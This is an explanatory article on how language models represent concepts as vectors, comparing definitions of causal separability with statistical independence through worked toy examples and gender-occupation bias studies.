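# Causal separability and statistical independence as criteria for how language models represent concepts

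## Words, contexts and concepts as vectors in a language model

A language model is a program that predicts the next word of a text by turning words and texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Researchers often find that a concept, such as the language of a text or the gender of the person in it, corresponds to a direction among these vectors. Causal separability and statistical independence are two criteria for deciding whether two such concepts are distinct. Roughly, two concepts are causally separable when each can change while the other stays fixed, and statistically independent when the value of one gives no information about the value of the other.

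Gender and occupation show why the choice of criterion matters. Women make up 90 per cent of nurses in the US Department of Labor figures used in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao et al., 2018). Written text has its own skews. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger et al., 2018) cites a count over 85 gigabytes of web news in which 9.2 per cent of the mentions of "doctor" are female. Language models reproduce such associations. When the models in *ProText* (2026), a benchmark for misgendering, were given text without gendered pronouns, the pronouns they introduced followed the stereotype, "she" for a nurse and "he" for a doctor. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) had OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, write stories about workers of unstated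 gender. Each later stage of training raised the odds that the worker was a woman, but the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted. Gadhia and colleagues also cite Thaler and colleagues, who found that an OLMo base model amplified the gender-occupation associations in Dolma, its training text.

A sentence can still describe a male nurse, and Rudinger and colleagues built their test on this fact. In one of their sentences, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger even though she, he or they knew it was too late, and only the pronoun changes between versions. Human readers agreed with the intended reading in 94.9 per cent of their answers. A model's directions for gender and occupation could count as separate, because a text can combine any gender with any job, or as mixed with each other, because gender and occupation are correlated in most text. Deciding between these requires a definite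 idea of what a "direction" for a concept is.

### The softmax rule

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of the model's computation. The model has read some text x, and it has computed from the whole of that text a single vector λ(x), the context embedding. It also stores, for every word y in its vocabulary, a vector γ(y), the unembedding vector. The probability that y comes next is

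P(y|x) ∝ exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)).

The expression λ(x)ᵀγ(y) is a dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The result is a score for the word. The exponential makes every score positive, and the sign ∝ means that the model then divides by the total over the vocabulary, so that the probabilities sum to one. This is the softmax rule. (Strictly, the vocabulary consists of tokens, some of which are only pieces of words. In LLaMA-2, the model that Park and colleagues study, "princess" falls into "prin" and "cess" and has no vector of its own.)

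Context embeddings and unembedding vectors have the same number of dimensions, 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but they belong to different spaces. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 unembedding vectors, which are fixed once training ends, while the context embedding changes with each word added to the text. The rule for predicting the next word only takes inner products between a context embedding and an unembedding vector, never between two vectors of the same kind. A concept can therefore have one direction among the unembedding vectors and another among the context embeddings.

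A made-up model with four words and vectors of two numbers illustrates the rule. In this model, the text "She sat on the throne, the" has the context embedding λ(x) = (0.5, 1).

| Word y | γ(y) | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (−1, 2) | 1.5 | 24% |
| queen | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 64% |
| man | (−1, 0) | −0.5 | 3% |
| woman | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 9% |

In a toy example, the first coordinate of each word vector represents gender and the second represents royalty. The coordinates of real word vectors are not labelled this way, so researchers have to look for directions that represent concepts.

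### Concepts and counterfactual pairs

A concept is a factor of variation in text. Park and colleagues model it as a latent (not directly observed) variable W, which is caused by the context and causes the output. For example, the words "She sat on the throne" make a female referent likely, which makes "queen" a likelier next word than "king". For simplicity, they treat concepts as binary and fix an order for the two values, writing male⇒female for the concept with W = 0 for male and W = 1 for female. They also assume that the output word determines the concept's value, so "king" implies W = 0.

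Under that assumption, a list of word pairs is enough to specify a concept. Each pair consists of two outputs, Y(0) and Y(1), that differ only in the value of W, such as "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". These are called counterfactual pairs because the second word is what the output would have been if W had taken the other value. Many words belong to no pair. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the context "He is my", where an ideal change of gender moves probability from "father" to "mother" and leaves the probability of "friend" unchanged. The English word "nurse" also belongs to no pair, since it specifies an occupation but not a gender.

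Park and colleagues can now say what a direction is. The vector γ̄_W is the concept direction of W (their own term is "unembedding representation") if, for every counterfactual pair,

γ(Y(1)) − γ(Y(0)) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

All the differences therefore lie on one ray. Their lengths, α, may vary from pair to pair, but they all point the same way, so the step from "king" to "queen" cannot run opposite to the step from "man" to "woman". The concept direction is unique except for its length. In the toy model both steps equal (2, 0), so (1, 0) can serve as the concept direction for gender.

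The observation behind this definition predates current language models. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces its prominence to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues that, in a recurrent neural network, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". This pattern does not hold for every relation between words. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test but under 30 per cent in a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set.

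Real unembedding vectors can satisfy the definition only approximately, and whether they do has to be tested. Park and colleagues took 27 concepts, including male⇒female (with pairs such as "actor" and "actress"), and estimated each concept direction as the average difference over its pairs. They then left out one pair at a time, measured how far its difference pointed along the average of the others, and compared the results with 100,000 differences between random words. The held-out pairs aligned much better than the random ones for every concept except thing⇒part ("bus" and "seats"). In *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), Marinov, Sharma and colleagues ran the same kind of test on newer models. In Qwen3-4B they found clean separation for male⇒female, somewhat weaker separation for most pairs of languages, and the weakest for close relatives such as Dutch and Swedish. Male⇒female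 is therefore among the concepts that fit the definition better, though Park and colleagues had only 11 usable pairs for it.

### What the concept direction predicts

The concept direction comes from word vectors alone, but it also gives a reading of contexts. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities: zero when the two are equally likely, positive when "queen" is ahead. Under the softmax rule both probabilities have the same total underneath, which cancels:

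log [P(queen|x) / P(king|x)] = λ(x)ᵀγ(queen) − λ(x)ᵀγ(king)
= λ(x)ᵀ(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = α λ(x)ᵀγ̄_W.

The log-odds are linear in λ(x). In the toy model they equal 0.5 × 2 = 1, which means odds of about 2.7 to 1, consistent with the 64 to 24 in the table. The log-odds for any other counterfactual pair of the concept are also linear in λ(x), with that pair's own α, so a single vector controls the choice between male and female words wherever the context leaves that choice open. Park and colleagues tested the prediction on random, unmatched passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish concept direction, estimated from word pairs, separated the two sets of passages.

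The derivation concerns only the choice within a pair, and Park, Nief and colleagues point out that log-odds within a pair are not probabilities. Suppose the toy text becomes less royal, so that λ(x) changes from (0.5, 1) to (0.5, 0). The probability of "queen" falls from 64 to 37 per cent and that of "king" from 24 to 13 per cent, but the log-odds between them stay at 1. Someone who looked only at the probability of "queen" would wrongly conclude that the text had become less female.

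The derivation also depends on the softmax, which acts only on the final layer. A modern language model computes many intermediate vectors before λ(x), and Lee and colleagues stress that the theorems do not apply to these vectors. This limitation matters because experiments on detecting and changing concepts tend to work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues regard the reason for this as an open problem.

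### Angles and correlations

Calling two concept directions geometrically separate requires a notion of angle, which an inner product provides. An inner product is a rule that takes two vectors and returns a number, from which lengths and angles can be computed. The most familiar is the dot product, which gives 5 for (1, 2) and (3, 1). Two vectors are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero, as it is for (1, 0) and (0, 1) under the dot product. A suitable matrix M defines another inner product, uᵀMv. If M has 2 on the diagonal and 1 off it, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have inner product 1 and are no longer orthogonal. Whether two concept directions are orthogonal therefore depends on which inner product is used. Park and colleagues use the causal inner product, under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal.

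Covariance measures whether two quantities go up and down together. Take each quantity's distance from its own average, multiply the two distances case by case, and average the products. Correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviation, or typical spread, of each quantity, so that it always falls between −1 and 1. In the toy vocabulary, with each word counted once, the gender coordinate and the royalty coordinate have covariance 0. Now imagine a text of ten words with four queens, one king, four men and one woman. Over that text the covariance is 0.6, and since both spreads equal 1, the correlation is 0.6 too. Not a single vector has changed. A correlation between concepts always belongs to some population of cases, and a vocabulary list and a body of text are different populations. (For vectors with thousands of entries, the covariance is a square table with one cell for every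 pair of entries. Park and colleagues, like Marinov and colleagues, compute it over the vocabulary.)

Correlation also does not measure differences in level. Across occupations, Rudinger and colleagues found a fairly strong correlation of 0.67 between the share of women in the US workforce and the share of female mentions in web news, but the news figures were systematically lower. For example, 38.5 per cent of managers were women, while 5.18 per cent of the mentions of "manager" were female.

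### Linear probes

Much of the evidence on what models represent comes from linear probes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's vectors. One collects many context embeddings, labels each with the value of a concept, and fits a vector β and a number b so that

P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(βᵀλ + b)

matches the labels as well as possible, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This looks just like the log-odds formula above, with β in the place of the concept direction. The difference lies in where the vector comes from. Counterfactual pairs fix the concept direction, whereas the labelled examples fix β, along with anything else that happens to go with the label in those examples. Park and colleagues give the case of French text that is disproportionately about men: a probe for gender could use the Frenchness of a text as a clue, and the concept direction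 would not.

In the toy model, suppose that most of the women in the training examples are queens. A fitted probe might then have β = (1, 1) and b = −1. It gives a 62 per cent chance of a female referent for the royal context (0.5, 1) and 38 per cent for the less royal (0.5, 0), while the concept direction gives 0.5 for both. The probe may well predict better than the concept direction on text like its training text, because royalty was informative there, but it is a worse measure of gender alone.

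A successful probe shows that a linear rule can recover the concept from the vector. Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, distinguish this from showing that the model uses the information to produce its output, which requires an intervention. A failed probe does not show that the information is absent, because it may be present in a form that no linear rule can recover.

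### The word "entangled"

Papers in this field use "entangled" in several senses. Marinov and colleagues apply it to linguistic features shaped by shared training data and scripts, and to the degraded directions they find for closely related languages. They also use it as the opposite of "independent" when they write that languages are neither fully independent nor fully entangled. Park, Nief and colleagues use the "off-target entanglement" of a probe to mean that contexts with the same probe score can still differ in the probability of the concept. In the loosest usage, "entangled" just means "correlated", as when gender and occupation are called entangled because most nurses are women.

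The useful meaning of entanglement is narrower and concerns changes to the representation. Suppose the text x stays fixed and we add to its context embedding λ(x) a multiple of λ̄_W, the steering direction for a concept W. This should change W and leave separable concepts alone. If a separable concept also changes, the two are entangled. By definition, a perfect steering direction cannot change a separable concept, so the question only arises for directions estimated from an actual model. In the toy model, adding (1, 0) to the context embedding raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" by 2 and does not change those of "king" against "man". Mistaking the probe's vector (1, 1) for the steering direction of gender would raise both by 2, making the text more royal as well as more female.

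A model that writes "she" after "nurse" does not by itself show entanglement in this sense. The word "nurse" is part of the context and may have moved λ(x) towards the female side, as it should in a model that predicts ordinary text well. Testing for entanglement would require holding the context fixed, moving λ(x) along the gender direction, and checking whether "nurse" becomes more probable relative to "doctor".

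## What it means for two concepts to be causally separable

Suppose a researcher steers a language model towards the female side of the gender concept, with the context fixed, and "nurse" becomes more likely relative to "doctor". This counts as a fault only if gender and occupation should be able to change separately. Researchers call such concepts causally separable. They use at least three definitions of the term, which give different answers about whether quite simple pairs of concepts are separable.

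### Free combination

Park and colleagues write Y(W=w, Z=z) for the output that results when the concept W has the value w and the concept Z has the value z. Two concepts are causally separable, on their definition, if this output is well defined for every w and every z. With two binary concepts there are four combinations to check. Male⇒female and English⇒French pass, because there is a word for each:

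| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king | queen |
| French | roi | reine |

Male⇒female and lower⇒upper (capitalisation) pass in the same way, with "king", "queen", "King" and "Queen".

English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not causally separable. If the first concept takes the value French and the second takes the value Russian, the output has to be both a French word and a Russian word. If only one of them changes from English, the output has to be both an English word and a word in the other language. A word can satisfy both concepts only when both values are English.

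Causal separability does not depend on how probable the outputs are. "Reine" may be a very unlikely next word in an English text, but gender and language are still separable. The phrase "well defined" leaves some room for judgement, though. German capitalises all nouns, so "freund" is a misspelling of "Freund" (friend). Language and capitalisation are therefore separable for German nouns only if misspellings count as outputs, since otherwise the lowercase German combination is missing.

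"Causally separable" on its own refers to this definition.

### Separate parts

Park and colleagues took their idea of a concept from an earlier paper on image generators, *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (2023), by Wang, Gui and colleagues. Veitch is an author of both papers, but the earlier definition is stricter. Two concepts W and Z are causally separable if the image Y splits into parts,

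Y = g(Y_W, Y_Z, ξ),

where Y_W is the part that W affects, Y_Z is the part that Z affects, ξ is everything else, and g is a differentiable (smooth) function that puts the parts together. One must be able to generate each part without knowing the value of the other concept.

Sex and species are the standard example of concepts that are not causally separable. Male deer have antlers and men do not, so nobody can draw the male features in a picture without knowing the species.

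The reason for the stricter condition lies in how these image generators work. Stable Diffusion, the system that Wang and colleagues used, starts from random noise and adjusts it over many steps. At each step it computes a score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the image: the direction of change that would raise the image's probability fastest, given the prompt. If the parts arise separately, the probability of the image is a product,

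p(y | w, z) = p(y_W | w) × p(y_Z | z) × (a factor that depends on neither w nor z),

and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so the score contains one piece that depends only on w and another that depends only on z. An editor can then replace the piece for W and keep the piece for Z. This is also why g has to be differentiable, since otherwise there would be no gradient to split.

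### No effect under intervention

Marinov and colleagues define two concepts as causally separable if intervening on one does not affect the distribution of the other. "Intervening" has a technical meaning, for which *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026), a paper on changing one feature of a language model without disturbing the rest, gives the standard account. A structural causal model assigns each variable a rule,

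X_i := f_i(Pa_i, N_i),

where Pa_i (the "parents") are the variables that directly cause X_i and N_i is random noise. An intervention overwrites the rule for one variable. To intervene on language, for instance, one replaces whatever normally decides the language with the instruction "French", and then looks at whether the probabilities of male and female have moved.

Marinov and colleagues credit their framework to Park and colleagues, but they define causal separability differently. For Park and colleagues, W and Z are separable if they can combine freely, which one can check with a dictionary before looking at any model. They then prove that if W and Z are separable, adding the ideal steering direction of W to a context embedding leaves the model's choice between the values of Z unchanged. Marinov and colleagues use a very similar property as their definition, so for them separability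 means the absence of side effects.

The choice of definition matters when an experiment finds a side effect. If two concepts are separable when their values can be combined freely, a side effect on a separable concept is evidence that the steering direction was badly estimated or that the model entangles the two concepts. If separability means the absence of side effects, the same result shows only that the concepts were not separable, so it cannot be evidence that the model entangles separable concepts.

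### The same cases under each definition

| Pair of concepts | Free combination | Separate parts | No effect under intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male⇒female and English⇒French, in words | Pass | Unclear | Pass |
| English⇒French and English⇒Russian, in words | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| English⇒French and German⇒Dutch, in words | Fail | Fail | Arguably pass |
| Sex and species, in images | Pass | Fail | Pass |

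The first row is marked "unclear" because words are not continuous in the way that images are, so a differentiable g makes no sense for them. Dropping that requirement doesn't give a useful test, because g could then be a dictionary that returns "reine" for "female" and "French", and every pair of concepts that combines freely would pass. Requiring a visible part of the word that marks it as female, like the ending of "lioness", doesn't give a useful test either, because "queen" and "reine" have no such part in common, so gender and language would fail.

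Marinov and colleagues differ from Park and colleagues on the third row. Leaving aside words that happen to share a spelling, no word is English or French and also German or Dutch, so the combinations do not exist. Still, one can push a model from English towards French and check whether its preference between "Hund" and "hond", the German and Dutch words for "dog", changes, which it need not. Marinov and colleagues take a near-zero inner product between two such contrasts as a sign of approximate separability. They also call Italian and Portuguese "causally separable" languages. This is a different usage again, because separability in the sense of free combination is a relation between two concepts, and Italian and Portuguese are two values of one concept.

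Sex and species pass the intervention test because it depends only on whether changing one concept changes the distribution of the other. Changing the species from human to deer need not change the probability that the individual is male. The antlers appear in the image, which is not part of the definition.

### The deer experiment

Wang and colleagues tested what happens when someone treats sex and species as separate parts of a representation, even though they don't separate. They used prompts about a buck and a doe to estimate the part that corresponds to sex, then used it to edit the prompt "a portrait of a nurse". The edit did not make the nurse male. Sex does vary separately from profession in other examples in the paper, including edits involving a mathematician and male and female nurses.

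A toy version with two visible features, antlers and a beard, shows what goes wrong. A 1 means that the feature is present.

| | Antlers | Beard |
|---|---|---|
| Buck | 1 | 0 |
| Doe | 0 | 0 |
| Man | 0 | 1 |
| Woman | 0 | 0 |

The step from doe to buck is (1, 0), and the step from woman to man is (0, 1). Adding the deer step to the picture of a woman gives her antlers but doesn't otherwise make her look male. All four combinations of sex and species exist, so the two concepts vary freely, but no single step changes sex in both species.

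The experiment is a single illustrated example, so it does not measure how often such edits fail. The failure could also have other causes. "Buck" has several meanings in English, and prompts about animals differ from portraits of people in many ways besides antlers, so the estimate of the sex direction may have been poor. The edits within one species are the better evidence that the method works, and together with the failure they fit the antler explanation.

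Park and colleagues avoid the problem for language by moving it from the definition of separability to the definition of a concept direction. Sex and species are causally separable in their sense because "man", "woman", "buck" and "doe" are all ordinary English words. For sex to have a direction, the step from "buck" to "doe" must also be parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". If it is not, the two concepts are still causally separable, but sex has no single direction that covers both species. Calling two concepts separable in this sense is therefore a weaker claim than in the paper on images, because it does not imply that either concept has a direction.

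### Causes in the world and freedom in the text

Gender affects which jobs people take, but whether this prevents gender and occupation from being causally separable depends on the definition. In an invented society with equal numbers of men and women, 20 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men become nurses, so nurses make up 11 per cent of the population. Chance determines each person's gender, and gender and chance together determine their job.

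If we make everyone a woman, the share of nurses rises from 11 to 20 per cent, so intervening on gender affects the distribution of occupation. If we instead make everyone a nurse, half of the population are still women, so intervening on occupation doesn't affect gender. Under Marinov and colleagues' definition, two concepts are causally separable only if neither affects the other, so gender and occupation are not causally separable in this society.

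*Superposition Without Interference?* also states a weaker condition, the principle of independent causal mechanisms, under which changing one rule neither affects the other rules nor gives information about them. The invented society satisfies this principle. The intervention on gender changes the overall share of nurses, but women still become nurses at a rate of 20 per cent because the rule for choosing a job is the same. Two variables can therefore have independent mechanisms even when one causes the other, but intervening on the cause still changes the distribution of the effect.

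Whether the two concepts can be freely combined does not depend on any of these figures. The society has some male nurses, but even if it had none, a novelist there could write about one. The language determines which sentences people can write, and a causal link between gender and careers does not rule any of them out.

Two concepts may also be correlated without either causing the other. *CausaLM* (2020), a method for explaining the decisions of text classifiers, illustrates this with the use of adjectives and the mention of a political figure, which may have a hidden common cause. For example, a newspaper's editorial line might influence both which politicians its writers cover and how many adjectives they use. Changing the politician in an article would not change how many adjectives the writer uses, so the pair would pass the intervention test despite the correlation. An article could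 also mention any politician with any number of adjectives. The correlation becomes a problem when someone measures the effect of adjectives on a classifier by comparing texts with many adjectives to texts with few, because the two groups also differ in the politicians they mention.

The result of the intervention test also depends on what one intervenes on. In the invented society, it was a person's gender. Rudinger and colleagues intervened on a finished text when they changed "she" to "he" in their sentence about a paramedic, and the paramedic's job stayed the same. On this reading, gender and occupation pass the test after all. This reading is also more natural for language models, where the concepts are properties of the output. Park and colleagues do not specify whether one concept may cause another. The social link between gender and jobs reaches a model mainly through the context,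 in phrases such as "She works as a".

### Words, phrases and sentences

Whether two concepts combine freely also depends on what counts as an output. Park and colleagues treat outputs as single words. English has no single-word male and female forms of "nurse", but French has "infirmier" and "infirmière".

| Output | Male nurse | Female nurse | Male actor | Female actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One English word | none | none | actor | actress |
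| One French word | infirmier | infirmière | acteur | actrice |
| An English phrase | a male nurse | a female nurse | a male actor | a female actor |

Gender is therefore causally separable from the choice between nurse and actor in French words and in English phrases, but not in single English words. If waiter replaces nurse, single English words are enough, because "waiter", "waitress", "actor" and "actress" cover all four combinations of gender and occupation.

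Park and colleagues prove that steering one concept leaves another unchanged, but only if the two are causally separable. Their outputs are single words, and male⇒female and doctor⇒nurse are not causally separable in this setting because English lacks the full set of four words: neither "doctor" nor "nurse" specifies a gender. So even with a perfect steering direction, the theorem does not guarantee that steering gender will leave the choice between "doctor" and "nurse" unchanged, though it does guarantee this for the choice between "actor" and "waiter".

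A model's vocabulary narrows the outputs further. LLaMA-2 has no vector for "princess", so "prince" has no counterpart. The same limit affects a later method by Park and colleagues for hierarchies of concepts. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that the method cannot handle cases such as Babe Ruth and "baseball player", because the name takes more than one token, and studies such cases in the model's intermediate layers instead.

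Allowing longer outputs makes more pairs of concepts causally separable, and at some point too many. A sentence can begin in French and end in Russian, so English⇒French and English⇒Russian are no longer clearly inseparable once whole sentences count as outputs. A sentence can even describe a Babe Ruth who never played baseball. Gender and occupation combine freely in sentences, as do nearly all pairs of concepts. The theorem is about the choice of a single next word, so applying it to sentences requires further argument.

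### Concepts without clean counterfactual pairs

The theory takes for granted outputs or contexts that differ in exactly one concept, and these are often hard to find. The definition of a steering direction, for example, uses pairs of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Let λ₀ and λ₁ be their context embeddings. The second has to make a female output more likely, and for every causally separable concept Z the pair has to satisfy

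P(W, Z | λ₁) / P(W, Z | λ₀) = P(W | λ₁) / P(W | λ₀).

Dividing out the probability of W gives P(Z | W, λ₁) = P(Z | W, λ₀). For example, among the male outputs, French words must be equally common after "She is the monarch" and after "He is the monarch". The same must hold among the female outputs and for every other separable concept. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs of prompts are hard to find, so they instead estimate directions from pairs of words and convert the result into a steering direction.

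Park and colleagues can drop a word pair if one of its words splits into several tokens, but they have no remedy for a token shared by several words, and they accept the resulting noise. For example, the French word "est" (east) is also the first piece of the English words "estuary" and "estrange", so English⇒French has no well-defined value for this token, even though their theory assumes that a concept's value can be read off the output.

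Marinov and colleagues built the pairs for 28 contrasts between languages from translations of single words, taken partly from a bilingual lexicon and partly from Google Translate. They describe these as a "practical proxy" for ideal interventions, but a translation can change more than the language. "Friend" has no gender in English, while French has "ami" for a man and "amie" for a woman, so a translator who picks "ami" also picks a gender. Marinov and colleagues reply that their results are consistent across many contrasts and three models, which suggests that peculiarities of individual words do not explain everything. This consistency is some reassurance about random errors but less about systematic ones, because the same translation habits lie behind the pairs for all three models.

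A more radical option is to let the language model produce the counterfactual. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) observes that most counterfactual texts rest on human judgement about concepts, and instead treats the model as a system of structural equations. A model can choose its next word by adding random noise to each word's score and taking the word with the highest total. Given a sentence the model has produced, the method finds noise values that would have led to it, intervenes on the model, and runs it again with the same noise to get the sentence the modified model would have written. This always yields a counterfactual, even when the language has no matching pair of words for the concept. But if an intervention meant to change gender also changes jobs, the counterfactual sentence will contain a different job, so such sentences cannot independently test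 whether the intervention changed only the intended concept. *CausaLM* has a similar limitation, since it too changes the model's representation of a text rather than the text itself.

Park, Nief and colleagues respond to the missing pairs by making room for them in the theory. They divide the vocabulary into counterfactual pairs and neutral words, which belong to no pair, and call a distribution concept-factorizable if

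P(y) = P_W(w) × P_Z(z) for a word y in a pair, and
P(y) = P_Z(z) for a neutral word.

Here w is the word's gender and z is what remains when gender is ignored, so "father" and "mother" both have z = "parent". Suppose that after "He is my", z is "parent" with probability 0.6 and "friend" with probability 0.4, and the gender is male with probability 0.95. Then "father" has probability 0.57 and "mother" 0.03. An ideal change of gender swaps these two probabilities and leaves "friend" at 0.4.

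In English, "nurse" and "doctor" would both be neutral words under this scheme, so an ideal change of gender should leave the probability of each unchanged. This supplies a standard for the case that the theorem about steering does not cover. But the scheme makes a strong assumption about the words that do come in pairs. Because P_W(w) is a single number for the whole distribution, the split between male and female in a given context has to be the same for every pair. The concept direction of Park, Choe and Veitch does not require this, because the step length α may vary from pair to pair. If λ(x)ᵀγ̄_W equals 1, the female word gets 73 per cent of the pair's probability when α = 1 and 88 per cent when α = 2. A French context also violates the assumption if an unnamed nurse is probably "infirmière" but an unnamed actor is as likely to be "acteur" as "actrice".

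## How separability differs from statistical independence: gender and occupation

A French context may make "infirmière" the likelier word for a nurse and leave "acteur" and "actrice" level. Gender and occupation are still causally separable there, because all four words exist, but they are not statistically independent. Two concepts W and Z are statistically independent when

P(W=w, Z=z) = P(W=w) × P(Z=z)

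for every pair of values w and z. Learning the value of one concept then leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged.

Take again the invented society in which 20 per cent of women and 2 per cent of men become nurses. Women make up half of the population and nurses 11 per cent, so under independence 5.5 per cent of the population would be female nurses. The actual share is 10 per cent. The odds ratio expresses this gap in one number. Write P(1,1) for the share of female nurses, P(0,0) for men in other jobs, P(1,0) for women in other jobs and P(0,1) for male nurses. Then the odds ratio is

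P(1,1) × P(0,0) / (P(1,0) × P(0,1)) = 0.10 × 0.49 / (0.40 × 0.01) ≈ 12.

A woman's odds of being a nurse are about twelve times a man's. If gender and occupation were independent, this odds ratio would be 1. The ratio would stay the same if there were twice as many women and the same share of them were nurses, so it allows a fair comparison between populations with different proportions of women.

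### Vocabulary, running text and contexts

The P in the definition refers to some population of cases, and two concepts can be independent in one population and dependent in another. Three populations matter for a language model. In the vocabulary, each word counts once. In running text, each word counts as often as people write it. The third population is contexts, the passages from which the model predicts the next word.

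Gender and language are causally separable whether or not they are statistically independent in a particular vocabulary or text. In a vocabulary of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", they are independent, since each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. Adding "wizard" without a female counterpart makes them dependent, because a third of the English words are now female, compared with half of the French ones. Real vocabularies have similar gaps, such as the missing "princess" in LLaMA-2. Word frequencies can also make gender and language dependent. If a history book uses "king" 60 times, "queen" 20 times, and "roi" and "reine" 10 times each, the odds of a female word in its text are three times as high in French as in English, even though its vocabulary is the original four words.

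Park and colleagues assume that causally separable concepts are independent in the vocabulary. In their example, learning that a random word is French reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They have to assume this because separability does not imply it, as the example of "wizard" shows. They state the assumption formally in terms of the numbers λ̄_Wᵀγ(y) and λ̄_Zᵀγ(y), which exist for every word y, so it also covers words such as "table" that have no gender. They add in a footnote that the assumption does not extend to words sampled from natural text, where separable concepts may well be correlated.

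Marinov and colleagues are less careful about this distinction. They write that "independent concepts" tend to have roughly orthogonal directions under the causal inner product, whereas Park and colleagues' definition refers to causally separable concepts. Replacing "causally separable" with "independent" is harmless only in a population where separable concepts are also statistically independent.

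Two concepts can be independent within each context but dependent when the contexts are pooled. Suppose that all hospital staff mentioned in text are either nurses or doctors. Half of all passages about hospitals concern wards, where 80 per cent of the staff mentioned are women and 80 per cent are nurses. The other half concern operating theatres, where both figures are 20 per cent. Within each kind of passage, gender and job are independent. Across all the passages, half of the staff are women and half are nurses, so 25 per cent would be female nurses if gender and job were independent. The actual share is (0.64 + 0.04) / 2 = 34 per cent, and the odds ratio is about 4.5.

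*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) describes the same effect inside a model. The method divides a model's vector into a part inside a concept's subspace (the directions that belong to the concept) and a part outside it. The model computes both parts from the same context, and this common cause makes them statistically dependent. To remove the dependence, the method defines an artificial distribution in which the two parts are independent. This distribution gives positive probability to pairs of parts that have zero probability in real text.

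### Independence requires every combination to occur

If concepts W and Z are independent, P(W=w, Z=z) is the product of P(W=w) and P(Z=z). When the values w and z both occur in a population, both factors are positive, so the product must be positive too. Two concepts are therefore dependent if some combination of their values never occurs although each value does. For example, English⇒French and English⇒Russian are dependent in a text with words from all three languages, because no word is both French and Russian.

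Separable concepts can still be statistically dependent. In the invented society, one per cent of people are male nurses, so every combination of gender and nursing occurs, but the two are still far from independent.

Roth, Ibrahim and colleagues (2022) call the weaker property factorised support in *Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support*. The support of a distribution is the set of values with non-zero probability, and it is factorised when it contains every combination of the variables' individual values. In their example, photographs mostly show cows on grass and camels on sand. Animal and background are strongly correlated, but the support is factorised as long as a few cows stand on sand and a few camels on grass.

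Factorised support is the nearest statistical counterpart of causal separability. It requires every combination of the concepts' values to occur, which implies that the concepts can combine freely. The converse is false because a particular text may lack a possible combination. A volume containing a French history of bachelor kings and an English history of queens, for example, might include "roi" and "queen" but neither "reine" nor "king". Independence implies factorised support, which implies separability, but neither implication holds in reverse.

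Under Park and colleagues' definition, independent concepts are always separable, except in the trivial case where one of them never varies. For example, in a text without any Russian, English⇒Russian has the value English for every English word. A constant is independent of everything, so English⇒French and English⇒Russian are then independent but not separable.

The stricter definition for images does leave room for them:

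| | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| **Separable** | Gender and language, with "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" each counted once | Gender and occupation, among workers in the United States |
| **Not separable** | Sex and species, in a picture collection with equal numbers of bucks, does, men and women | English⇒French and English⇒Russian, in a text with words from all three languages |

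The pair of sex and species comes from the deer example in *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models*. In the collection described in the table, half of the deer and half of the humans are male, so sex is statistically independent of species. The two are still not causally separable because of how the features look, and changing the numbers of pictures could neither cause nor fix this. Under the free-combination definition, this pair would move to the top row of the table.

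The product p(y_W | w) × p(y_Z | z) in the image definition does not imply that the concepts are statistically independent. Both probabilities are conditional on the values of the concepts, so the condition does not restrict how often w and z occur together. It could hold even if nearly all nurses in the pictures were women.

Statistical independence still matters when estimating a concept's direction. The paper's method estimates the sex direction from prompts such as "a man" and "a woman", assuming that both produce the same distribution over every other concept. If "a woman" also produces more pictures of nurses, the estimated direction will include some nursing, even if the two concepts are causally separable. The paper treats this as a matter of writing suitable prompts, which it describes as often not too hard.

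### Gender and occupation in text

Gender and occupation belong in the top right cell because each job has both male and female workers, but in very unequal proportions. In the US labour figures used in the early studies of gender bias, 90 per cent of nurses and 38.5 per cent of managers are women. The odds that a worker is a woman are 9 to 1 for nurses and about 0.63 to 1 for managers, an odds ratio of about 14.

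Women can be scarce in the news without gender and occupation being statistically dependent. In the web news counts, women account for 9.2 per cent of the mentions of "doctor" and 5.18 per cent of the mentions of "manager". The odds ratio between these two jobs is about 1.9, so learning that a news story is about a woman gives only a little evidence on whether she is a doctor or a manager. If the two shares were equal, gender would be independent of the choice between the two jobs, however small the shares were.

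The same distinction applies to Gadhia and colleagues' finding that later stages of training raised the odds of a female worker in a model's stories while occupational stereotypes persisted. If training doubled the odds of a woman in every job, the odds would rise from 9 to 18 for nurses and from 0.63 to 1.25 for managers, but the odds ratio between the two jobs would still be 14. A model can therefore write about many more women without weakening the association between gender and jobs.

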